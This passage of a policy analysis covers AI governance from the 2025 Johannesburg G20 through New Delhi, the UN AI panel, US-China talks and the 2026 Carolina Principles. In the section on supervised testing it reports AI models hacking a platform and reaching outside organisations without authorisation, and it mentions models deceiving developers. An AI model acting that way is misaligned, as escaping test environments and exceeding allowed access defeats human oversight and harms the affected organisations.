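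South Africa refused to let its president hand over to a junior official and called the request a breach of protocol. Kelly accused Ramaphosa of obstructing a smooth transition. At the close of the summit, Ramaphosa struck the gavel and declared that the presidency now moved to the United States, but no American was there to receive it. A diplomat of Dillard's rank was to complete the transfer at the foreign ministry (DIRCO). DIRCO's *President Ramaphosa notes US statement on South Africa's G20 participation* (2025) confirms that an embassy official received the documents there. By then Trump had announced that he would not invite South Africa to Miami.

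### What leaders wrote about AI

In the G20 (2025) declaration, leaders "reaffirm" the G20 AI Principles and recall what they wrote at New Delhi and Rio. They list twelve matters that "must be addressed" for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy:

- human rights, fairness, ethics and biases
- transparency and explainability, accountability and regulation
- safety and "appropriate human oversight"
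- privacy, data protection and data governance

As at New Delhi, they do not say who must address these matters or by when. They do not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm. They recognise the UN's role in promoting cooperation on AI, again alongside that of other forums.

The more practical half of the section concerns two projects. Leaders "welcome" the launch of the AI for Africa Initiative, through which G20 members and the African Union can work together on AI if they choose to. They only "note" the establishment of UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which helps governments write AI policies, using other countries' experience and research.

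South Africa had wanted ministers to agree on a text before the leaders met. Its AI task force was due to end with a ministerial statement, according to Farmer's Weekly's *G20 Task Force Three*, but the meeting in Cape Town on 30 September produced only a chair's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025). Comparing that statement with the leaders' text shows what changed over the next eight weeks.

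| Subject | Chair's statement, 30 September | Leaders' declaration, 22 November |
|---|---|---|
| G20 AI Principles | Acknowledged | Reaffirmed |
| AI for Africa Initiative (voluntary) | Acknowledged | Launch welcomed |
| Computing power for African countries | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
| Money and technical help for African AI | Voluntary contributions | Voluntary contributions |
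| UNESCO's policy facility | Welcomed | Noted |
| UN texts on AI | Two General Assembly resolutions welcomed; Global Digital Compact recalled | None mentioned; UN's role recognised |
| Right of each jurisdiction to regulate AI | Affirmed | Not mentioned, though "regulation" is on the list |
| Open-source software and deepfakes | Discussed | Not mentioned |

The chair's statement is more detailed, as expected of a document that did not bind the other members. The leaders put more authority behind the African initiative but weakened the sentence on computing power, replacing the promise "we will promote" with "we encourage the promotion", which leaves the action to others.

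The verb used for UNESCO's facility changed in the opposite direction. The leaders also left out a phrase from the chair's September description, which had presented the facility as helping countries write policies that respect human rights. Argentina's dislike of UN programmes might explain both changes, but that explanation does not appear in any account of the talks.

### What the AI for Africa Initiative has delivered

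The initiative has large training targets but, so far, little public evidence of results. Ramburuth and colleagues list 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff to be trained in using AI and handling the problems it brings. They also list 2,000 teachers and students and 30 education policymakers, from 15 countries, and an African incubator to support 1,500 researchers. In May 2026, six months after the summit, they still described all of this as future work and gave no figures for people trained. Neither the African Union nor UNESCO appears to have published any since.

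The leaders set no budget for the initiative and did not say how much computing power African countries should get. They encouraged members to give money and technical help voluntarily. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025) quotes people in the field who wanted budgets, better digital infrastructure and finance for African technology companies straight away.

Money for African AI has come from outside the initiative. The United Arab Emirates, a guest at the summit, announced $1 billion there for AI infrastructure and services in Africa, according to Startup Scene's *$1B African AI Infrastructure Expansion Unveiled by UAE at G20 Summit*. In February 2026 the African Development Bank (2026) and the UN Development Programme launched a plan to raise up to $10 billion by 2035. The G20 may have helped by drawing attention to the subject, but counting these schemes as results of the initiative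 would greatly overstate its success.

### What the boycott changed

South Africa would probably not have got a declaration if American negotiators had attended and followed their instructions. The US had written that it could not support consensus on any document from South Africa's presidency, and a member that attends can block consensus by refusing to agree. Its absence, like that of member A in the earlier veto-player example, allowed the others to adopt a declaration.

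Ministers failed to agree on an AI text in September, and leaders agreed on one in November after the United States had left the talks, but the US departure may not explain the change. *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025), from Research ICT Africa, a policy institute that advised the host, attributes the September failure to "key G20 Member States" that did not support South Africa's agenda. It does not name them, so the American role is uncertain. The institute says the agenda included the working conditions of miners and data labellers and the energy and water that data centres use. The leaders left all of this out of their AI section, and may have agreed because they asked for less.

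The wording was also weaker than what leaders had accepted at Rio, with the Biden administration present. At Rio, they had called the UN's role "critical" and asked for developing countries' voices in international discussions. In Johannesburg, they dropped "critical" and referred to the voices of "developed and developing countries", although developed countries already had a voice. They also left out Rio's references to UNESCO's ethics recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions. Ramburuth and colleagues note that wording on including workers and bridging the digital divide was lost too, though leaders mentioned digital divides elsewhere in the declaration.

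Perhaps the most important change was in what leaders promised to discuss. At New Delhi they had promised further discussions on "international governance for AI", but in Johannesburg the discussions were "to unlock the full potential of AI", share its benefits and mitigate its risks. They also didn't mention the scientific panel and global dialogue that the UN had created three months earlier. Since the US was absent, this suggests that American opposition was not all that had kept the others from writing something more ambitious about international rules.

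Leaders also dropped a reference to fossil fuel subsidies that had appeared in G20 declarations since 2009, even though the United States was not there to oppose it. The G20 Research Group counted more commitments in the final text than in the second draft but judged most of them weak. Some governments may have been reluctant to provoke the United States, the next host, and Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Russia had objections of their own.

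Comparison with the Chapel Hill statement of 2026 gives more support to the idea that the US absence helped. In that statement, issued with the United States in the chair, ministers mention neither the UN nor human rights and only "acknowledge" earlier G20 work on AI. The Johannesburg leaders kept stronger references to all three. But the United States drafted the Chapel Hill statement as well as attending, so the comparison probably exaggerates what an American delegation could have removed from South Africa's text. The boycott seems to have helped the other members keep some older language on AI, but not go beyond it.

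The other members lost the agreement of the government whose companies build much of the world's frontier AI. The immediate loss for safety was small because the leaders asked nothing specific of those companies. A list of issues that "must be addressed" would not have changed how OpenAI or Google tests a model even if Trump had endorsed it, and the United States had already accepted the 2019 principles. The absence would have mattered far more if the others had agreed on testing requirements or a threshold for severe risk, because they would have needed American cooperation to apply either to most of the leading developers.

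The loss for African access to AI was more practical. American companies design most of the advanced chips and run the largest cloud services, so US government support would have helped a plan for computing power. The United States was also about to take over the G20 presidency. ISS Today reports that within two weeks of the summit, the Trump administration had announced that its presidency would focus on limiting regulation, securing energy supplies and pioneering new technologies. The AI for Africa Initiative therefore began its first full year with a G20 host that had taken no part in agreeing to it.

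## New Delhi, the UN dialogue and US–China talks, 2026

G20 ministers did not adopt an AI text under the American presidency until September 2026. By then the United States had signed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi, voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel and arranged AI talks with China. The Trump administration was willing to accept voluntary principles and deal directly with Beijing, but it opposed any body that might come to supervise AI globally.

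### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the AI summit series, in February 2026. It lasted five days and was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The summit's declaration is dated 19 February.

The declaration has seven parts, which India called chakras: access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills, secure and trusted systems, and resilient and efficient AI. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles as voluntary. In the text reprinted in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, participants state that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

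Officials had settled that opening in advance. A revised draft sent to EU governments, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), begins with the same words but leaves a blank for the number of countries. That number is still slightly uncertain. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 endorsements on 21 February, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, probably because a few came late. Both totals include international organisations, so headlines about "88 countries" slightly overstated the number of countries.

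The United States signed the declaration, as did China, Russia, the EU and the United Kingdom. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation and told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration gave no institution any power over the signatories. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* had interpreted his speech at the UN in September 2025 as a sign that he was also sceptical of voluntary compacts. That interpretation was too broad, since his government joined such a compact five months later.

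The United States' reasons for accepting this text after refusing the one in Paris a year earlier are less clear. Reports at the time attributed the refusal to the Paris text's references to inclusivity and the environment, but the New Delhi declaration opens with the idea of sharing AI's benefits widely. The host may have mattered as much as the wording. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, during the same summit, and rejecting India's declaration that week would have been awkward.

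Britain signed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris, which it had criticised on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text is no more precise on either subject, although it does have a heading on security. This makes it more likely that Britain refused in Paris partly to stay close to the United States.

### What remained of safety

Before the summit, India had called that part of its programme "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration changed "safe" to "secure". Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, while safety also covers harm that a system causes when nobody is attacking it, such as when a model deceives its own developers.

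Participants in New Delhi did not repeat the Bletchley warning of catastrophic harm or return to the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned in Seoul. Their main offer on trust was a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice for governments and companies to use voluntarily. A group of AI companies separately promised to publish statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Both would be useful, especially in India, but neither is similar to the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds.

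American participation probably did little to weaken the declaration's language on severe risks. The Paris signatories, who did not include the United States, had already dropped those risks, so by 2026 there was no stronger language left for the United States to remove. The hosts again focused on investment. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced infrastructure commitments of more than $250 billion, according to NewsX.

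### The vote on the UN panel

On 12 February, a week before the New Delhi declaration, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote and objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the call for a vote, according to the United Nations.

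Of the UN's 193 members, 121 recorded a position, 117 of them in favour. The other 72 recorded no position. Small missions often miss votes because they are short of staff, and a few countries lose their vote by falling behind on their dues, so most of the 72 were probably not making a point about AI.

AP (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, promised the panel would supply "rigorous, independent scientific insight". American scientists could join despite the American vote because the experts serve in a personal capacity and need no approval from their own governments. The panel includes two scientists from the United States and two from China. The experts' terms run until 11 February 2029, three weeks after President Trump is due to leave office.

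The panel produced its first report in time for the UN's global dialogue in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Its 40 members had never worked together and had less than five months. They met the deadline partly because they only had to review existing research.

### The first global dialogue in Geneva

The UN dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres said in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that it gave every country a seat at the table for the first time. The programme included safety, accountability and human oversight, but much of the discussion was about who has AI and who does not. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mostly in the United States and China.

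China's speaker in the first-day session on "bridging AI divides" was Jia Guide, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). Sending the resident ambassador is ordinary practice and takes a government little effort, whereas sending a minister from Beijing would have shown that China gave the meeting special importance. The United States came to Geneva as the leading opponent of a UN role, having voted against the panel whose report informed the discussion.

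The speakers' rank mattered less in Geneva than it would at a G20 summit. Governments had no joint text to adopt, so sending a minister rather than an ambassador gave them no extra power to block one. Rank may matter more at the second meeting, in New York in 2027.

### Évian, BRICS, Shanghai and APEC

The smaller groups also took up AI in 2026, each in a form that suited its host. In June, France brought executives of frontier AI companies into the G7 leaders' talks at Évian, according to Brookings. Talking to executives is quicker than writing another Hiroshima code, and a company can change its conduct without waiting for seven governments to agree. But a conversation gives outsiders less to check than a written code does.

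In July 2025, BRICS leaders had issued a separate statement on AI governance that called for the UN to play the central role. India took over the BRICS chair in 2026, so the government that gathered American and Chinese signatures in New Delhi was also chairing the group most committed to a UN role.

China pursued AI cooperation through its own annual event, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025 a world organisation for AI cooperation, perhaps based in that city. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, on 17 July 2026. These countries are obvious candidates to join the proposed organisation. But a partnership with China is weaker than membership of a body with a charter, which would give the 28 a say over each other's conduct and China's.

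President Xi also used the conference to present China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and offered developing countries training programmes. Quartz (2026) reports this alongside a discussion in Beijing about limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models. If China adopts such limits, its partners may get open models that are some way behind the best ones.

APEC leaders adopted a five-year AI initiative in South Korea in 2025, with both the United States and China taking part. China hosted the leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions were compatible because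 Xi was asking for cooperation between two governments, which Trump had already accepted.

### From guardrails to a dialogue

American and Chinese officials had tried talking about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but the effort stalled. The two countries' leaders discussed the subject again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to The Next Web, they signed no framework on AI, and when asked on the flight home what guardrails they had discussed, Trump answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time".

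China announced the agreement first. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the talks when Geopolitechs published *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed them in interviews.

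The Shanghai conference can't have prompted the talks, because the leaders had agreed to talk two months before the 28 partnerships in Shanghai existed. Chinese state media claimed in the summer, according to Asia Times, that Washington sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after those partnerships. Fear of Chinese competition may well have been one of Washington's motives.

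In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, outside experts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed a modest agenda in which the two sides would exchange technical practices without negotiating an agreement. They wanted the talks to cover cyber threats, misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. Drawing on the failure in 2024, they also advised each government to send technical experts along with senior officials.

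Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what they had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

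| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

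The two versions are so close that officials must have worked from a shared draft, but they use different names for the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, yet China published its own list the next day and wrote "AI" throughout. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it concerned the one point that anybody could check immediately.

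### The incident channel

Neither government defined an incident. Stan reports that American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, which might cover a large cyberattack by an AI system or a powerful model running outside its developer's control. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the notice each side would have to give the other is also unclear. As things stand, a government could discover a dangerous failure and not disclose it without breaking any commitment.

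The channel could still be useful. Some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", and a hotline can work without a definition of a crisis. If an AI system in one country attacks a power grid in the other, the first country's government may badly want to explain that it did not order the attack. It will need a number to call and someone with the authority to answer. Without further rules, though, neither government would have to share information that embarrasses it.

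Officials on both sides described the talks in ways that suited their wider policies. China called them an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Kratsios wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That risk seems remote when only two governments are talking and either can stop at any time.

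ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The memorandum may matter more for AI than the dialogue, because armed forces already have procedures for calling each other about accidents.

The bargain also covered attendance. According to China's list, the two governments support each other in hosting the APEC and G20 summits, and each leader intends to attend the other's summit. China supported the US as G20 host even though the US had excluded South Africa, China's fellow BRICS member.

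### The military agreement in Shenzhen

Trump kept his half of the promise and met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report relies on that interview and cites no written statement from either government.

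Bessent left the scope of the agreement unclear. In one interview, he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations. The broad version would bar a drone from selecting and attacking a single vehicle without a person taking part, while the narrow one would allow it if the attack was not major. He also didn't explain what counts as human involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system is involved but has little control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

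Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control is consistent with the agreement Bessent described, but it was about the technology in general and was not the same promise. A better precedent is the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered a single decision, and the White House included it in its written account of the meeting. The 2026 agreement is potentially much wider, but the reports of it rest on the recollection of one American official, Bessent. He had been with Trump in Shenzhen and had led the preparations for the incident channel, so he was well placed to know, but he was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's major achievements.

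*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders were friendly but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on advanced chips for China, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that this rivalry would not affect the military agreement. He may be right if both governments fear an accidental war more than they want the advantage of faster weapons. But a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to automate as well, and neither leader has proposed a way to check compliance.

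### What two governments can settle

The US and China moved faster than the UN. They agreed on an incident channel four months after Guo's announcement. UN members took eight months to negotiate the terms of the panel and dialogue, and nearly six more to appoint the experts. But the General Assembly had to write detailed rules for two new bodies, while Washington and Beijing published a few lines each.

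Trump and Xi could also discuss military AI, which the UN bodies have to exclude. They needed to speak only for their own armed forces, whereas a large forum would need the agreement of many armed forces with different fears. If the agreement is real, it covers the two strongest military users of AI but does not bind the forces of Russia, India or any other country.

Large forums are better than US–China talks at addressing access to AI, but only up to a point. When American and Chinese officials discussed chips, they focused on which ones China may buy. Countries with very little computing power took no part in those talks, but their needs were near the top of the agenda in New Delhi and Geneva. However, those meetings could not make the United States or China supply any chips. China alone chose the partners for the training Xi offered in July, and it can withdraw the offer.

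A common text also gives outsiders something to hold a government to. A journalist in Nairobi can ask any signatory of the New Delhi declaration what it has done to act on it, but would have little to cite beyond Bessent's interview when asking about the military agreement.

The UN process can continue without the United States, but the talks with China require both governments to attend. The United States voted against the UN panel, and the panel still wrote its report. If American officials stay away from New York in 2027, the other 192 members can still meet.

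## The Carolina Principles, September 2026

The United States could not stop the UN's work on AI, but as holder of the 2026 G20 presidency it could draft that group's next text on the subject. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios of the White House hosted the G20's Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Ministers adopted a joint statement and a separate document, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. They differ in several places from what Washington had requested and from what newspapers reported.

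### What Washington asked for

A White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new regulatory organisations to oversee AI, according to Geo News. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, calls this a procedural argument, because Washington was asking other governments not to create bodies that could write rules. The request mattered most for frontier AI, because few existing agencies have staff who can test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities, whereas a medicines agency can assess an AI system that reads X-rays.

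Kratsios also wanted members to reserve new rules for "novel considerations", according to prepared remarks that Rozen (2026) reported. Geo News reports that he told ministers a new technology does not always bring new policy problems. He accepted that some technologies need new rules. According to IANS, his example was commercial drone delivery, because existing aviation rules did not suit it.

American officials were asking other members for a promise that their own government was not ready to make, because it had not ruled out a new AI regulator at home. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that officials were still debating one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, told the ministers by video that he opposed a new body because there was already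 "a thicket of laws that apply to AI".

### No ban on new regulators

Ministers wrote nothing in either text about whether governments should create new regulators. Yet *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, says the principles call for avoiding new regulatory bodies. A scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai made the same mistake nine days later in Global Times' *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026). Both may have relied on what American officials had said they wanted.

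The nearest passage in the G20 principles is a call for governments to apply existing sector-specific frameworks "where appropriate", so that they can use the expertise and enforcement tools they already have. A government could do this and still set up a regulator for whatever existing agencies don't cover.

Washington got a softer version of its request about new rules. One concession was the change from "reserve" to "focus". Another, the word "adequately", appears only in the principles. In the statement, ministers want new regulation to focus on matters that existing frameworks "cannot address", while the principles have "cannot adequately address". If an AI system attacks a hospital's computers and the hospital can sue the developer under existing liability law, the statement's wording might count against a new rule on testing models, but a government can use the principles' wording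 to reply that compensation after an attack is not adequate protection.

Rozen and Whittington reported from Kratsios's speech that countries had agreed to avoid entirely new regulations for AI, which is stronger than either version. RYT9's headline, *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*, describes a warning against overly strict rules, but ministers warned about "outdated or inflexible" rules, which strict rules need not be.

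The Carolina Principles also never mention AI. They cover emerging technologies in general, which helps explain why Kratsios could recommend them for any invention under any legal system. It also means they offer no guidance on problems peculiar to frontier AI, such as what a government should do when a model acts against its developer's instructions.

### Six pillars and 24 principles

AI appears in the longer joint statement, which ministers divided into six "pillars".

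| Pillar | Main content |
|---|---|
| Pro-innovation policy frameworks | Adaptable and proportionate policy; a summary of the Carolina Principles |
| Technology for opportunity and prosperity | AI in public services, starting with pilots that governments evaluate before expanding them |
| Skilled technical workforce | Retraining, apprenticeships and AI teaching for the young, partly through a voluntary "AI Prosperity Compact" |
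| Intellectual property for AI | Copyright, trade secrets and fair payment; each country decides how copyright applies to AI |
| AI for standards and standards for AI | AI tools that compare countries' standards; competition between models |
| Industrial innovation and supply chains | Investment, and fewer barriers such as slow permits and forced technology transfer |

The second pillar is the most practical. Ministers planned to choose promising uses of AI in public services, develop a measure of success for each, and use the results to decide what to fund. A health ministry following this approach would try an AI appointment system in a few clinics before buying it for the whole country. Most governments would probably have accepted this sensible advice from any host.

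The Carolina Principles are divided into three groups, which cover a technology's path from the laboratory to the market. The words "We aim to" introduce all 24 principles.

The first group has seven principles on research. Governments aim to fund basic science, simplify grant applications and move publicly funded inventions into commercial use. They also aim to preserve and share results from abandoned projects.

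The second group has eight principles on testing and early sales. Several concern regulatory sandboxes, trials in which a regulator relaxes certain rules. Governments would use the results to write or revise regulations. They would also act as early customers for new products and make it easier to get permits for pilot projects.

The nine principles in the third group deal with wider adoption and include most of the advice on regulation. Governments aim to rely on existing law where possible, fill gaps without duplicating protections, and update requirements that no longer fit the technology. These updates could make rules stricter or looser. The last principles in the group cover infrastructure, training and voluntary international cooperation.

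The argument for faster permits is that "supervised environments carry lower risk", which was an awkward claim to make about AI in September 2026. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes two incidents that companies disclosed in July. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers on their own during security testing. Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. Ministers probably had in mind trials supervised by a regulator, which these were not, and the principle also has to fit drones and medical devices, but a supervised test of an AI model carries less risk only if the model cannot get out of the test environment.

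### Wording for both sides

Governments that want lighter regulation can quote the principle on opportunity cost, meaning the benefits people lose while they wait for a system. If a regulator spends a year checking an AI system that detects tumours, the opportunity cost includes the tumours doctors miss that year that the system would have found. Ministers asked governments to consider this "among other factors". They wrote no matching principle on the harm from releasing a system too early, though the other factors could include it. The omission matters for frontier AI because the worst outcomes have not happened and are harder to measure than a delay.

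The EU can use the preference for existing, sector-specific rules to defend its AI Act, which the US government dislikes, even though that preference also looks like a win for the American approach. The Act had been in force for two years by the time ministers met, so it too is an existing legal framework. The principle puts more pressure on governments that have not yet passed a broad AI law, because they would have to explain why their older laws are inadequate.

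The ministers' call for members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" is similarly useful to both sides. It supports the American case against a UN regulator, but it also helps the EU defend its digital rules. The Star reports that the Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease those rules. A European official can answer that the United States itself asked members to develop their own policies.

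Those who want stronger oversight can point to five pieces of wording:

- "Risk-based" stands beside "sector-specific" in the statement's opening paragraph, although it does not appear in the Carolina Principles.
- "Trustworthy" appears throughout both texts, but ministers did not define it.
- Fundamental freedoms appear in both texts. In the principles, ministers uphold the commitments that members already have.
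- Members may still take part in "international discussions". The phrase leaves room for the UN dialogue without encouraging anyone to attend.
- Ministers acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019, but in the pillar on public services and not in the one on regulation.

Most of the language that favours light regulation consists of instructions to governments, such as to apply existing rules, focus new ones or consider the downsides of delay. The language on the other side consists largely of adjectives and reminders of earlier promises. A finance ministry could therefore use the Carolina Principles to argue against a new AI agency more easily than a safety regulator could use them to argue for more staff.

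### The comparison with Johannesburg

The United States chaired the meeting at Chapel Hill, and South Africa was absent. Ten months earlier, the leaders at Johannesburg had written four paragraphs on AI without the United States.

| Subject | Johannesburg leaders, November 2025 | Chapel Hill ministers, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Among the matters that "must be addressed" | Not mentioned; respect for "fundamental freedoms" |
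| Human oversight | "Appropriate human oversight" must be addressed | Not mentioned; "human-centric" innovation and adoption |
| Bias and explainability | Both must be addressed | Neither mentioned |
| United Nations | Its role in AI cooperation recognised | Not mentioned; "international discussions" allowed |
| Africa | AI for Africa Initiative welcomed | Not mentioned |
| G20 AI Principles | Reaffirmed | Acknowledged |
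| Severe risks from frontier AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The ministers at Chapel Hill had plenty of room to cover the missing subjects. Their statement runs to seven pages in the British government's published copy, and nearly all of it concerns technology, whereas the leaders in Johannesburg also had to cover debt, energy and food. But ministers rank below leaders, so the fairer comparison with Johannesburg will be whatever leaders adopt in Miami.

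The change was large for Africa. Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* lists computing power, skilled people, representative datasets and digital infrastructure among the things the AI for Africa Initiative should promote. At Chapel Hill, ministers mentioned developing countries only once, in a sentence about helping them develop and run intellectual property systems. Such help may be useful, but it also benefits foreign companies that own patents and copyrights. Ministers also encouraged access to "secure and trustworthy AI models" but did not offer the chips or data centres that a country needs to build its own.

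The two texts are closer on safety than they first appear, because neither mentions models that deceive their developers or help someone make a weapon. But Johannesburg's list included safety, while the Chapel Hill ministers used the word only once, to name a kind of data that AI could help trading partners compare. Elsewhere they wrote "secure", as the New Delhi drafters had in February.

### What China, Canada, the EU and Japan wanted

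Jiang Chenghua, China's vice commerce minister, had requested a UN role in standards and support for open-source AI, but China got neither. He also wanted members to share AI research and technical experience while protecting intellectual property, according to Yicai, and he cited President Xi's call for a global governance framework with broad support. He met separately with the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations.

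China accepted the texts anyway. Kratsios told reporters on the first afternoon that it had signed the Carolina Principles, but he did not give them a copy. The Yicai report mentions the joint statement but not the principles. The Global Times commentary does not mention that the Chinese government agreed to the principles, and attacks them as a way to spread American chips, cloud services and models abroad while export controls hold China back. It warns that a developing country could gain access to foreign AI without gaining the ability to build its own.

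The worry about an American technology bloc has some basis. A fellow at an American think tank told Reuters that Chinese open models had made Washington more anxious to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem". Lutnick said after the meeting that he saw no reason to ease restrictions on chip exports to China. Beijing may still have thought the texts harmless, since ministers wrote nothing about export controls and left AI policy to each government. It may also have wanted to avoid disrupting an American meeting three weeks before Xi was due in Washington.

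Canada's delegation planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety", according to Geo News. Ministers wrote a good deal about public trust, but mostly as something governments build through digital literacy and training so that more people adopt new technology.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said after the meeting that recent attacks by rogue AI models required governments to coordinate closely, but that it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries". The ministers did not mention the attacks. Yet the EU could accept the text without giving up anything in its own law, and refusing would have exposed it to more American pressure.

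Japan sent its trade and industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, according to RYT9's summary of a Kyodo report. Press accounts of the meeting do not report what position he took. In the statement's pillar on supply chains, ministers endorsed "data free flow with trust", an approach to moving data across borders that Japan introduced during its G20 presidency in 2019.

### The European Commission's questions to AI companies

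The EU had begun to enforce its AI law just before its officials travelled to North Carolina. AFP reported that the European Commission said on 1 September, as the ministers gathered, that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, eight days before the meeting opened. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of AI models, so he is close to the recipients.

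The Commission confirmed the requests to the press. Virkkunen told Euractiv in late August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named them and does not appear to have published the letters.

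The power to request this information comes from the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out. A provider that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler says they were less simple than that. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the law's term for the most capable ones, also received questions about their additional duties, which include testing a model for dangers, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

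The requests are a preliminary step, and the Commission may never open a formal investigation. They were not a reply to the Carolina Principles, since the Commission gained its powers under a timetable set years before. But they came from the AI Office, a new regulatory body of the kind that Washington was asking other governments not to create. The EU had accepted the Chapel Hill texts and continued with its own regulation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was still covering the matter in October.

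### Technology executives at the meeting

Technology executives were prominent on the programme. On the first day Kratsios spoke by video with Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. On the second, Lutnick was to host Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Tom Brown of Anthropic and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. Axios attributes the split between the two sessions partly to rivalry between Lutnick's department and Kratsios's office. Lutnick had insisted on guests who would attend in person.

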